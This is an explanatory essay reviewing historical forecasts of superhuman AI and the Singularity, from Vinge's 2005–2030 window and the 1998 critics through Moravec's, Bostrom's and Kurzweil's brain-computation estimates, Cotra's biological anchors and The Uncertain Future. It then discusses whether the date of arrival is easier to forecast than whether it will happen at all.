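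The other forecast did better. Its early limit was correct, since nothing of the kind happened before 2005. In late 2026 it is too early to judge its late limit, 2030, unless one accepts the disputed claims that the event has already happened. Vinge wrote in 2003 that he still considered the range reasonable, though this was not yet much of a test because the range didn't begin until 2005. He died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, almost seven years before the end of the range, as Popular Science reported in *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*.

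Vinge never gave a probability, so how much the wait so far should count against him depends on what he meant by "surprised". It also depends on whether he was forecasting that the event would happen at all. Read literally, his sentence is about an event that "occurs" after 2030, so it doesn't cover the possibility that superhuman intelligence never appears.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. In September 1998 he ranked the outcomes he would bet on. A very sudden takeoff from networks of many small processors came first. Second was no Singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of large systems. Human enhancement and a gradual merging of humanity with its technology tied for third. A stand-alone AI, the subject of most forecasts now, was not among the four he named. Since he ranked "never" second, he could hardly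 have been nearly certain of an arrival by 2030. His forecast window makes more sense as a conditional, in which the event would probably fall within that window if it happened at all.

The table shows two invented ways of turning his window into probabilities. Both give 5% to the years before 2005 and spread the chance of an arrival inside the window evenly over its 26 years. They differ in how much probability they give to later dates and to no arrival at all.

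| | Nearly sure it will happen | Less sure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2005 | 5% | 5% |
| 2005 to 2026 | 76% | 55% |
| 2027 to 2030 | 14% | 10% |
| After 2030, or never | 5% | 30% |
| **2027 to 2030, if 2026 ends without the event** | **73%** | **25%** |

The more confident version of Vinge's forecast gave a 19% chance that the event would not happen by the end of 2026, and the less confident version gave a 40% chance. Neither probability is low enough to discredit him. But the first version still makes the event likely by 2030, because it puts hardly any probability on later dates, while the second now makes it unlikely by then.

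If anything, the first column makes Vinge's forecast look better than it should. It puts the chance of an arrival within the original thirty years at about 70%, and someone who writes that an event "will occur" by a certain date usually means a higher probability than that.

### Signs that it would not happen

In 1993 Vinge described what the world should look like if his forecast was wrong. He expected the clearest sign to be hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers would be very powerful but couldn't be improved further, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard it as a golden age, although progress would have ended. He thought this could happen if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, or if the physicist Roger Penrose and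 the philosopher John Searle were right to doubt that a machine could have a mind.

Part of this came true on schedule. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising in about 2004, at between three and four gigahertz. But they stopped because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers continued to fit more transistors onto each chip. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 had about 125 million, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip of 2022, had 80 billion. The H100 is about seven times larger, but it still has almost ninety times as many transistors per square millimetre. Chip design became more complex, and engineers did manage to automate it.

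Vinge (2005) refined the prediction in a talk to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, saying he thought that if hardware levelled off, simple and repetitive structures such as memory would probably keep improving while other kinds stopped. Something like this happened. The H100 chip consists largely of thousands of copies of fairly simple arithmetic units. Vinge had listed this pattern as a feature of a world without a Singularity, but large neural networks turned out to need exactly this kind of chip.

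By then he had come to think that software was the bigger obstacle. His notes of 2003 say that the 1993 essay missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organise it. He summed this up in a half-serious law that he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law (Moore's Law being the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). If $H$ is the effectiveness of the hardware, then the greatest possible effectiveness of the software is

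$$E = k \log H$$

where $k$ is a constant. When $H$ doubles every two years, $\log H$ rises by the same amount every two years, so software improves in a straight line however fast the hardware grows. Vinge admitted that he had no way of measuring the "effectiveness" of software and said that he wasn't claiming the law was true.

Even if the law were true, it would not be enough to prevent the Singularity. $E$ would still rise in a straight line and eventually pass any fixed level, including the human one. If better software sped up hardware research in proportion, $E$ would grow exponentially. The law rules out only growth that becomes infinite on a particular date. Machines would stay below human level permanently only if hardware also stopped improving. In his 2005 talk, Vinge suggested that unmanageable software would eventually hold back research in physics and materials, and that hardware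 performance would then level off.

He had proposed a way to tell which future was coming. In 1998 he wrote that how people wrote programs would be better evidence than disasters in large software projects, since some disasters would happen in either case. If people kept treating programming as engineering, with every step specified, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, but if the most powerful systems came to depend on unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably on its way. He thought that in ten or fifteen years it might be best to describe such systems in animal terms. In 2005 he added that programming might come to resemble training or teaching.

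This was an excellent prediction. By 2013, fifteen years after 1998, neural networks that learned from examples were overtaking hand-written programs at recognising images. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, and the people who train them often can't predict what they will do. The obstacle Vinge most feared has therefore mostly gone, which is good evidence against his main reason for expecting failure. It is much weaker evidence about his dates, because a method can work well and still take decades to surpass the best humans.

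Some of the signs he expected before a Singularity are harder to judge. He thought automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until it caused lasting technological unemployment, not just movement of workers between sectors. Automation has taken over much skilled work, such as programming, but lasting technological unemployment has not clearly appeared. He also thought that radical ideas would become commonplace faster. Early in his career they had taken decades to spread, and by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he conceded that his imagination might just be getting worse with age.

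Vinge repeatedly considered that the Singularity might not happen. In 1998 he suggested that people imagine it was 2050, the Singularity had not happened, and they had to write an essay on why this had been obvious all along. In 2005 he advised his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to prepare for several scenarios instead. His scenarios were a collapse of all computing, a permanent plateau, the Singularity, and a society in which computers enforce every law. He considered the Singularity the most likely future that was not a disaster. His 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, was called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* These later statements are more careful than his 1993 paper, in which he had extrapolated a trend.

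### The critics of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought people had talked a lot about the singularity but seldom examined it. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and a two-week public email discussion followed in September 1998.

Vinge noted in his replies that critics most often objected to his claim that nobody can know what comes after the singularity. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he had called the future "completely unknowable beyond that point". He liked to compare people in that world to goldfish in ours. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and so should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, if slowly. The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that even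 a butterfly predicts people well enough to avoid them.

Other critics gave examples of what one could predict. The physicist Michael Nielsen said no mind, however intelligent, could send a signal faster than light or quickly solve problems that mathematicians have proved intractable. Nick Bostrom thought superintelligent machines would probably keep whatever values their makers gave them and reshape the world to suit those values. He also warned that if the outcome were unknowable, nobody would have any reason to try to improve it.

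Vinge conceded a good deal. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be beyond us, but he was prepared to defend only the claim that they would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He even described a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly easily. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but a vast amount of unconscious work would give it extraordinarily good intuition. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson 1998), Hanson said he was mostly satisfied with this and that the remaining dispute was about speed.

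The critics made a stronger case there. The philosopher Max More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he didn't see why superintelligence should follow quickly. Billions of human-level minds already exist, and they have not yet worked out how to make a smarter one. He also thought the effects of a superintelligence would be gradual, because it would need money, the cooperation of slower people and companies, and time for its experiments to run. Hanson added that researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Computers had been making chip designers more productive for decades, but chips were not improving any faster, because the designs had also become harder.

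Vinge replied mainly with his analogy to evolution, in which each faster way of running simulations had sped up progress. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be much safer, but he expected a fast one. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains had not become any faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much acceleration in progress. Finney suggested that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold. That is possible, and it would explain why faster computers had not accelerated progress much, but it doesn't help anyone predict when computers will pass that threshold.

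Yudkowsky had a more definite argument for speed. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years and that human-equivalent computers take over the research. The first doubling then takes two years, but afterwards the computers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. This is hyperbolic growth again, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware's doubling time, and that hiring twice as many hardware researchers next year would hardly halve it. Yudkowsky then said he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback.

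Yudkowsky also believed that the Singularity was good and nearly inevitable. Vinge found this view attractive and distrusted it for that reason. He noted that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims together, whether or not they were true.

Hanson eventually gave up trying to focus the discussion. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Hanson wrote that Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to defend them. This is a little harsh regarding speed, since Vinge did offer his analogy, but an analogy can't show whether a change would take a week or fifty years.

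Vinge based his dates on the hardware trend, and he defended that choice against another critic, Alexander Chislenko. Chislenko had observed that forecasters always seem to get excited about whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population until it slowed down, then energy use, and now computing power. Vinge agreed, but answered that computing deserved special attention because it had a plausible connection with the creation of superhuman intelligence. This is a fair answer, and von Foerster could not have said the same about population. But to get a date from a curve of computing power, a forecaster also has to know how much computing a mind requires, and Vinge left that number to others.

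## Dates from the computing power of the brain, 1988 to 2024

Hans Moravec had been working on that number for about twenty years when Vinge gave his NASA talk. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he wrote programs that judged distance by comparing two camera images, but the laboratory's computer was far too slow to run them in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it needed much faster computers, and he tried to work out how fast they had to be and when people could afford them. Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil later used much the same method.

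### How a brain estimate becomes a date

The forecaster first estimates $B$, the number of operations a second that a computer would need to do the work of a human brain. The next step is to find out how many operations a second a fixed sum of money buys today, $C_0$, and how many years that figure takes to double, $d$. If the trend continues from a starting year $t_0$, the same sum buys a brain's worth of computing in the year

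$$t = t_0 + d \log_2 \frac{B}{C_0}$$

Suppose 1,000 dollars buys $10^9$ operations a second in 1998 and the figure doubles every 18 months. If a brain performs the equivalent of $10^{14}$ operations a second, computing has to become 100,000 times cheaper before 1,000 dollars buys as much. That takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years. The table shows the result for three brain estimates and three doubling times.

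| Brain estimate (operations a second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| $10^{16}$ | 2021 | 2033 | 2045 |
| $10^{19}$ | 2031 | 2048 | 2064 |

With an 18-month doubling time, each factor of ten in the brain estimate delays the forecast date by only five years. The largest estimate in the table is 100,000 times the smallest, but the date it gives is only 25 years later. This is why hardware forecasters thought they could estimate the date, even though nobody knew the brain's computing power to within a factor of a thousand.

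The date is just as sensitive to the other assumptions. For a brain of $10^{16}$, changing the doubling time from 12 months to 24 moves the date from 2021 to 2045. Someone who spends 100 million dollars can buy 100,000 times as much computing as someone who spends 1,000 dollars, and so reaches the brain's computing power 25 years sooner.

Moravec's early forecasts were wrong because they assumed a much larger budget than AI research received. He first estimated the brain's computing power at $10^{12}$ operations a second, by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match this in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new one-chip computers, for a few billion dollars. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) suggested that machines might equal people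 "perhaps by the next decade". But no government started such a project. By the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting even a supercomputer for AI, so he asked when ordinary researchers could afford the hardware. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, gave a date of 2020 or 2030 for a computer costing 10,000 dollars.

### How much a brain computes

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from one small part, the retina, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need $10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$ instructions a second to match the retina. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, and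 got $10^{14}$ instructions a second. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got $10^{13}$. He changed the method because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and he thought evolution would make the most of each unit of volume. Hanson (1998) and other readers discussed this with him in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons, and wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's later figure might be too small, but he must have meant too large, because his numbers make it 10 to 100 times too large.

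Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If he had put the brain at $10^{16}$ instructions a second, an efficiency of one three-thousandth would have seemed about as plausible.

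Another method is to count the signals that pass between neurons. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to $10^{17}$. He took this as an upper limit and Moravec's $10^{14}$ as a lower one. Kurzweil (2001), in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, got $2 \times 10^{16}$ by assuming 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. Sandberg counted links between groups of about 100 neurons and got $10^{16}$.

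These counts are higher mainly because they measure the brain's activity rather than the useful work it does. If a thousand neurons fire together to send one reliable message, a computer may need to send that message only once. Moravec argued that the result of a computation is what matters, "not the fuss in doing it". This is a good reason to prefer his approach for the retina. But nobody had a program to compare with the parts of the brain that do reasoning and planning, so he had to assume they were about as efficient as the retina.

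In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added two more comparisons of this kind. A simulation of how people locate sounds implied $10^{14}$ for the whole brain, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum implied $10^{15}$. He settled on $10^{16}$ to be cautious, and thought $10^{19}$ might be necessary to copy a particular person's mind. He thought the agreement between the estimates supported all of them. But each one extrapolates from a small region that engineers already understood, so they could all be wrong if the rest of the brain works differently.

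A brain may also be limited by how fast it moves information. In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts estimated the brain's speed at between $0.18 \times 10^{14}$ and $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links in a large network. This was less than ten times the speed of the best supercomputers of the time.

### The dates that followed

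Bostrom estimated when the world's fastest supercomputer would match a brain, whatever it cost. The record in December 1997 was $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second. Depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach his lower estimate of $10^{14}$ between 2004 and 2008 and his upper one between 2015 and 2024. Moravec also used $10^{14}$, but their dates were about twenty years apart because Bostrom set no limit on cost. Bostrom didn't trust Moore's law beyond about 2012, though his later dates depended on it.

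Kurzweil was more confident. He argued that computing had become cheaper through five successive technologies since the 1890 US census, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and that a sixth would take over when chips reached their limits. He also thought that progress was speeding up. By his count, computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2001. (A *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* on an online forum complains that he picked technologies that fit his law and left out the many that don't.)

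Kurzweil used these trends to date both human-level AI and the Singularity. He predicted human-level AI for 2029. In 2005 he expected 1,000 dollars to buy $10^{16}$ operations a second by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer. He had already predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people could not tell it from a human in a text conversation.

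Kurzweil got his date of 2045 for the Singularity from a separate calculation. He expected 1,000 dollars to buy $10^{26}$ operations a second by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then perform a total of $10^{35}$ operations a second. Dividing that by the $10^{26}$ operations a second that ten billion human brains perform, at $10^{16}$ each, gives his factor of a billion.

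AI Impacts pointed out a small flaw in this calculation, which compares the computers made in one year with all the brains alive at the time. The calculation also relies heavily on progress speeding up. Kurzweil wrote that if his estimate of the brain's computing power were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. For that to be true, computing power would have to double about every ten months. If it doubled every 18 months, the delay would be 15 years.

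### Hardware without software

Moravec argued that slow computers had been holding AI back, in answer to the objection that a fast computer still needs the right program to be intelligent. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI budgets shrank and researchers bought cheaper machines, so their programs still ran at about a million instructions a second, roughly the power of an insect's brain. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

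Robin Hanson was not convinced, noting that Moravec's examples all came from fields such as vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were difficult because of how much a program had to know, and faster computers might not help with those. Another commentator, the physicist Wlodzislaw Duch, mentioned the Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its computers could make each second and had achieved little.

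Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, funders shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and use a computer that costs the same, would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make the necessary discoveries by then, because discoveries depend partly on luck and more people have more chances. Hanson answered that the model needed to include how many discoveries were required and how fast people made them. Otherwise, he said, the best plan might be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

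Moravec had in effect admitted that AI needs both computing and discoveries, but he had a trend only for computing. Bostrom tried to date the discoveries. He expected that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them, and called this "a wild guess". Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and based his extra decade for software on brain scanning, whose resolution was doubling each year. As AI Impacts notes, he never showed how long it would take to turn better scans into working software. By 2003, Vinge had also conceded that software might be the real obstacle.

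A date based on hardware is therefore at best the earliest that smarter-than-human intelligence could arrive, which is how Vinge treated it. Even that date could be too late, because a program organised better than the brain might need fewer operations.

### Estimating the cost of training

Moravec's 1998 paper also suggested part of a better answer. He expected manufacturers to run the learning once on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and copy the result into every robot. Modern AI works much like this. Programmers write a fairly short learning procedure, which adjusts billions of parameters, the numbers inside a neural network, as the network processes a huge amount of data. Computing power can therefore replace much of the programming.

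In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this idea in a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, to forecast when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the total number of operations needed to train such a system, whereas the older forecasts had estimated how many operations per second a computer needs to run a mind.

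She used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", and gave each a probability of being about right.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | It takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network on the scale of a brain learns from tasks that take seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks that take hours or days | 30% |
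| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks that take weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all animal brains performed during evolution | 10% |

She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The lifetime anchor shows how the older brain estimates entered the calculation. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had reviewed them and thought $10^{15}$ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough. At that rate, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in thirty years, which is about $10^9$ seconds. The evolution anchor came to about $10^{41}$ operations, and the others fell in between.

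Cotra then projected when developers could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit. While all three trends continue, the effective computation in the largest training run grows tenfold about every two and a half years. Her median year was about 2050.

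In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and progress had been faster than she expected. She was also picturing a somewhat easier milestone, AI that could automate AI research, so part of the ten-year change came from a different definition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that AI systems use computation so differently from brains, let alone from evolution, that none of these quantities need be close to what training requires. Cotra's range covers seventeen powers of ten, which partly answers him. But her median depended on her judgement of how to divide the probability between anchors. Someone who believed only in the evolution anchor would have given a much later date from the same trends. Cotra replaced a guess about how long the software would take with several guesses about how much computation it would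 need, which is an improvement because people can check some of them. For example, Google's language model PaLM used about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations in training in 2022, more than a human brain performs in thirty years, and it was not transformative. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which she had given a probability of only 5%.

### How the dates turned out

The hardware forecasts did well on the whole.

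| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: $10^{13}$ for 10,000 dollars | 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998: $10^{14}$ for 1,000 dollars | Before 2030 | Met by about 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1997: $10^{14}$ in a supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1997: $10^{17}$ in a supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: $2 \times 10^{16}$ in a supercomputer | 2010 | About three years late |
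| Kurzweil, 2005: $10^{16}$ in a supercomputer | Early 2010s | Met in 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: $10^{16}$ for 1,000 dollars | Around 2020 | Missed |

Moravec's 1998 forecast was very good. In 2025 a home graphics card that performed just over $10^{14}$ ordinary arithmetic operations a second went on sale for 2,000 dollars, which is about 1,000 dollars in 1998 money. (The card needs a computer to run in, but many AI programs use shorter numbers, which it processes several times faster.)

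Kurzweil's record is worse because he expected progress to keep speeding up. His *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives a figure of half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, or $5 \times 10^{14}$ for 1,000 dollars, which is a twentieth of what he had expected by 2020. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, although he had once thought it had already fallen to a year. At that rate, 1,000 dollars will buy $10^{16}$ operations a second in about 2030 and the $10^{26}$ in his Singularity calculation in the 2070s.

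He nevertheless writes in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", and still gives 2045 as the date. He now says that by then people will have extended their minds many millions of times by connecting them to computers. That is about a thousand times smaller than the billionfold increase he predicted in 2005.

Forecasts of what the hardware would make possible mostly failed. Moravec's suggestion of human-level machines in the 1980s failed completely, and in 1998 he was still hoping for AI "around 2020". According to a list of his predictions in Computerwoche, Kurzweil expected computers to be able to simulate an entire human brain by 2025, but nobody had simulated a working one by then. When supercomputers passed $10^{14}$ in 2005, Bostrom added a postscript saying that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have happened. In 2008 he explained that he had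 only been making the case for superintelligence by 2033, and gave it a probability of less than 50%.

Bostrom's guess about software was wrong. He had written that backpropagation, which works backwards through a neural network to calculate how each connection contributed to an error, didn't scale well and was biologically unrealistic. He therefore expected AI to need learning rules taken from the brain, and hoped neuroscience would supply the answer by 2012. That year, a neural network trained by backpropagation won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Backpropagation scaled extremely well with much faster hardware and more data, and today's leading systems use it. This supports Moravec's belief that computing power was the main thing holding AI back, but it also shows that matching the brain's computing power was not enough to determine the date.

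Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 was bold in 1999 and is still open. He recalls on the page *Ray Kurzweil* that about 80% of several hundred experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that human-level AI would come, but thought it would take a hundred years. He has kept the date since then, but his descriptions of the event have varied. Sometimes he means passing the Turing test. He told Science Friday it means that a computer "can do anything a human can do", and told PC Gamer that human-level intelligence generally means matching the most skilled people in a particular domain.

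In late 2026, with just over three years left, the easier versions look likely to come true, if they haven't already. AI systems converse fluently, write software and solve very hard mathematical problems. The strictest version is much less certain, because AI systems still need people to direct and check many long projects, and robots can't do most ordinary manual work. Kurzweil also has a bet on the Turing test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he describes as much harder than other interpretations of the test.

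If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date partly for the wrong reasons. He expected computing power equal to a brain's to cost 1,000 dollars by around 2020, and he expected engineers to develop the software by studying the brain. AI companies instead spent billions of dollars on computing and trained networks on enormous amounts of human writing, with little help from brain scans. He was right that cheaper computing would make human-level AI possible, but he didn't account for how much companies would be willing to spend.

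## "Whether" and "when" as separate questions

Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that somebody would eventually build human-level AI and tried only to predict when. Between about 2008 and 2013, several writers began to ask separately whether smarter-than-human intelligence will ever exist and, if so, when it will arrive.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed with Kurzweil that superintelligent machines were compatible with the known laws of physics, but rejected his dates. If forced to guess, he would predict "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" before human-level AI. His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions about intelligence. He compared the problem to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove. Even the best mathematicians had been unable to say how far away a proof was.

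Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson had mistaken his own ignorance for knowledge that AI was far off. A problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or a hundred. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were near and when they were distant. This is a good objection to Aaronson's estimate, but it doesn't support an early date, because someone with poor information can't rule out a long wait either.

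In a 2009 video conversation, Yudkowsky asked Aaronson whether it was obvious that within one to ten decades people would build an AI that could improve itself until it was superintelligent. Aaronson said he saw no reason in principle why this could never happen. They disagreed mainly about the time scale, and "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to Aaronson. Luke Muehlhauser quoted the conversation in a 2013 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked.

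So they agreed about whether and disagreed enormously about when. Muehlhauser pointed out that their two estimates have very different consequences for policy. If AI may take over the direction of history within decades, people need to start work now on making it safe. If it is thousands of years away, they should deal with other problems first. (In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, so he presumably no longer thought the wait would be that long.)

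### The Uncertain Future

In the same year as that conversation, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute released The Uncertain Future, a web application that calculated a probability distribution over arrival dates from a user's beliefs. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explained in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that they built it because the best-known futurists each told a single story about the future, and Kurzweil gave ranges of dates without saying how probable they were. They added that psychologists had found even experts become too confident about a scenario once they can picture it clearly.

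According to The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, users went through four groups of questions:

1. Is human-level AI possible in principle?
2. If research continues as usual, how long will it take?
3. What if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupts the research?
4. What if ways of enhancing the human brain speed it up?

The opening question concerned only AI that runs on non-biological computers. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined human-level AI by its ability to solve problems, take initiative and achieve goals in the real world. The AI did not have to be conscious, have a sense of humour or be capable of love, so a user could answer 100% while believing that no machine will ever be conscious.

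For the timing, the model included two ways to build AI. Programmers might copy the brain in software without fully understanding how it works, or they might design an AI from a theory of intelligence. The date for copying the brain depended on how much computing a simulation needs, how long Moore's law continues, and when neuroscientists can scan and understand the brain in enough detail. Users gave a best guess and a degree of uncertainty for each. Most questions used a log-normal distribution, a bell curve for the logarithm of a quantity, which suits numbers known only to within a few factors of ten. If a user's best guess for the brain was $10^{16}$ operations a second, with an uncertainty of one factor of ten, the program gave about a two-thirds chance to the range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$.

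The program combined these answers in a continuous-time Bayesian network, a model in which variables can change at any moment and affect how likely others are to change. It followed each possible future until AI arrived, a catastrophe happened, or the year reached 2070, so the results could not distinguish an arrival in 2090 from one in 3000.

Many users found that the future they thought most likely had a probability below 50%. For example, if a story about the future depends on five independent things, each 70% likely to go as expected, the whole story has a probability of $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Rayhawk and colleagues also hoped that people who disagreed could identify which component they disagreed about. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear war could use experts' figures for it and argue only about computers.

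The model's biggest simplification was to treat a user's uncertainties as independent, though the FAQ acknowledged that they aren't. A working simulation that has to include every neuron, for example, needs both more computing and better scans than a coarse one. Suppose each requirement has a 20% chance of being easy to meet, and an early arrival depends on both being easy. The chance of an early arrival is then 4% if the two are independent and 20% if they always go together. The tool therefore gave too little probability to very early and very late dates.

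A probability here describes how much someone would bet, given what they know. It can therefore apply to whether something is possible in principle, even though the answer is simply yes or no. According to the FAQ, people make such judgments all the time. For example, people crossing a road look out for cars but not for falling anvils, although they have no statistics about anvils.

### Why the date can look more tractable

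Most of the questions in The Uncertain Future were about time. Other writers divided the subject in a similar way. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), argued that a rapid takeoff would follow human-level AI, and left aside whether anyone could build such an AI. Hutter assumed without argument that everything in nature, including the human mind, is computable. Hardly anyone has argued outright that "when" is the more tractable question. People treat it as a working assumption, as their choice of questions shows, and it isn't hard to think of reasons for it.

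Brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so physics must allow it. People who accept this may feel that only the date is left to discuss, but a brain doesn't prove that an ordinary computer can do the same work, that anything much smarter can exist, or that people will manage to build it. Similarly, the Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy, but engineers still don't know when a fusion power station will be worth building.

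A working example is also very little help in predicting the date. Birds had shown for millions of years that heavier-than-air flight was possible. In October 1903 the *New York Times* correctly held that people could eventually build a flying machine, but estimated that it might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers did it about two months later.

Another reason is that people can test dated claims. A prediction of human-level AI by 2029 will prove right or wrong by the end of that year, so the forecaster gets feedback and can improve. Waiting can't confirm a prediction of "never", because the event might still happen later, so a forecaster who makes that prediction gets feedback only if the event happens.

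Forecasters also have measurements that bear on the date. Muehlhauser's best example was chess. In 1989 David Levy asked 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. One gave the right year, 1997. Thirteen gave earlier years, twenty-eight gave later ones (eleven of them 2010 or later), and one answered "never". Chess programs had improved steadily for two decades, and in 1990 Kurzweil came very close to the right year by extending the trend.

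Chess was an unusually easy case, because everyone knew how good a program had to be. For AI in general, Muehlhauser wrote, forecasters need a measure that improves predictably and a level on that measure that reliably indicates human-level AI. He knew of none that met both conditions. He also doubted that anyone could predict the necessary insights. According to one story, the mathematician David Hilbert said in the 1920s that everyone in his audience would live to see one famous problem solved, some would see a second solved, and none would see a third. Mathematicians solved the third within a few years and the second in 1994, and the first was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

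Finally, "when" matters more than "whether" for most decisions. Moving the median year for superintelligence from 2080 to 2035 would change far more people's plans than raising the chance that it ever arrives from 80% to 95%.

Others think the date is the harder question. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It) divides predictions into easy and hard calls, and counts the exact date of dangerous AI as hard. Its example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. When he warned the United States government about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have known that the first test was six years away.

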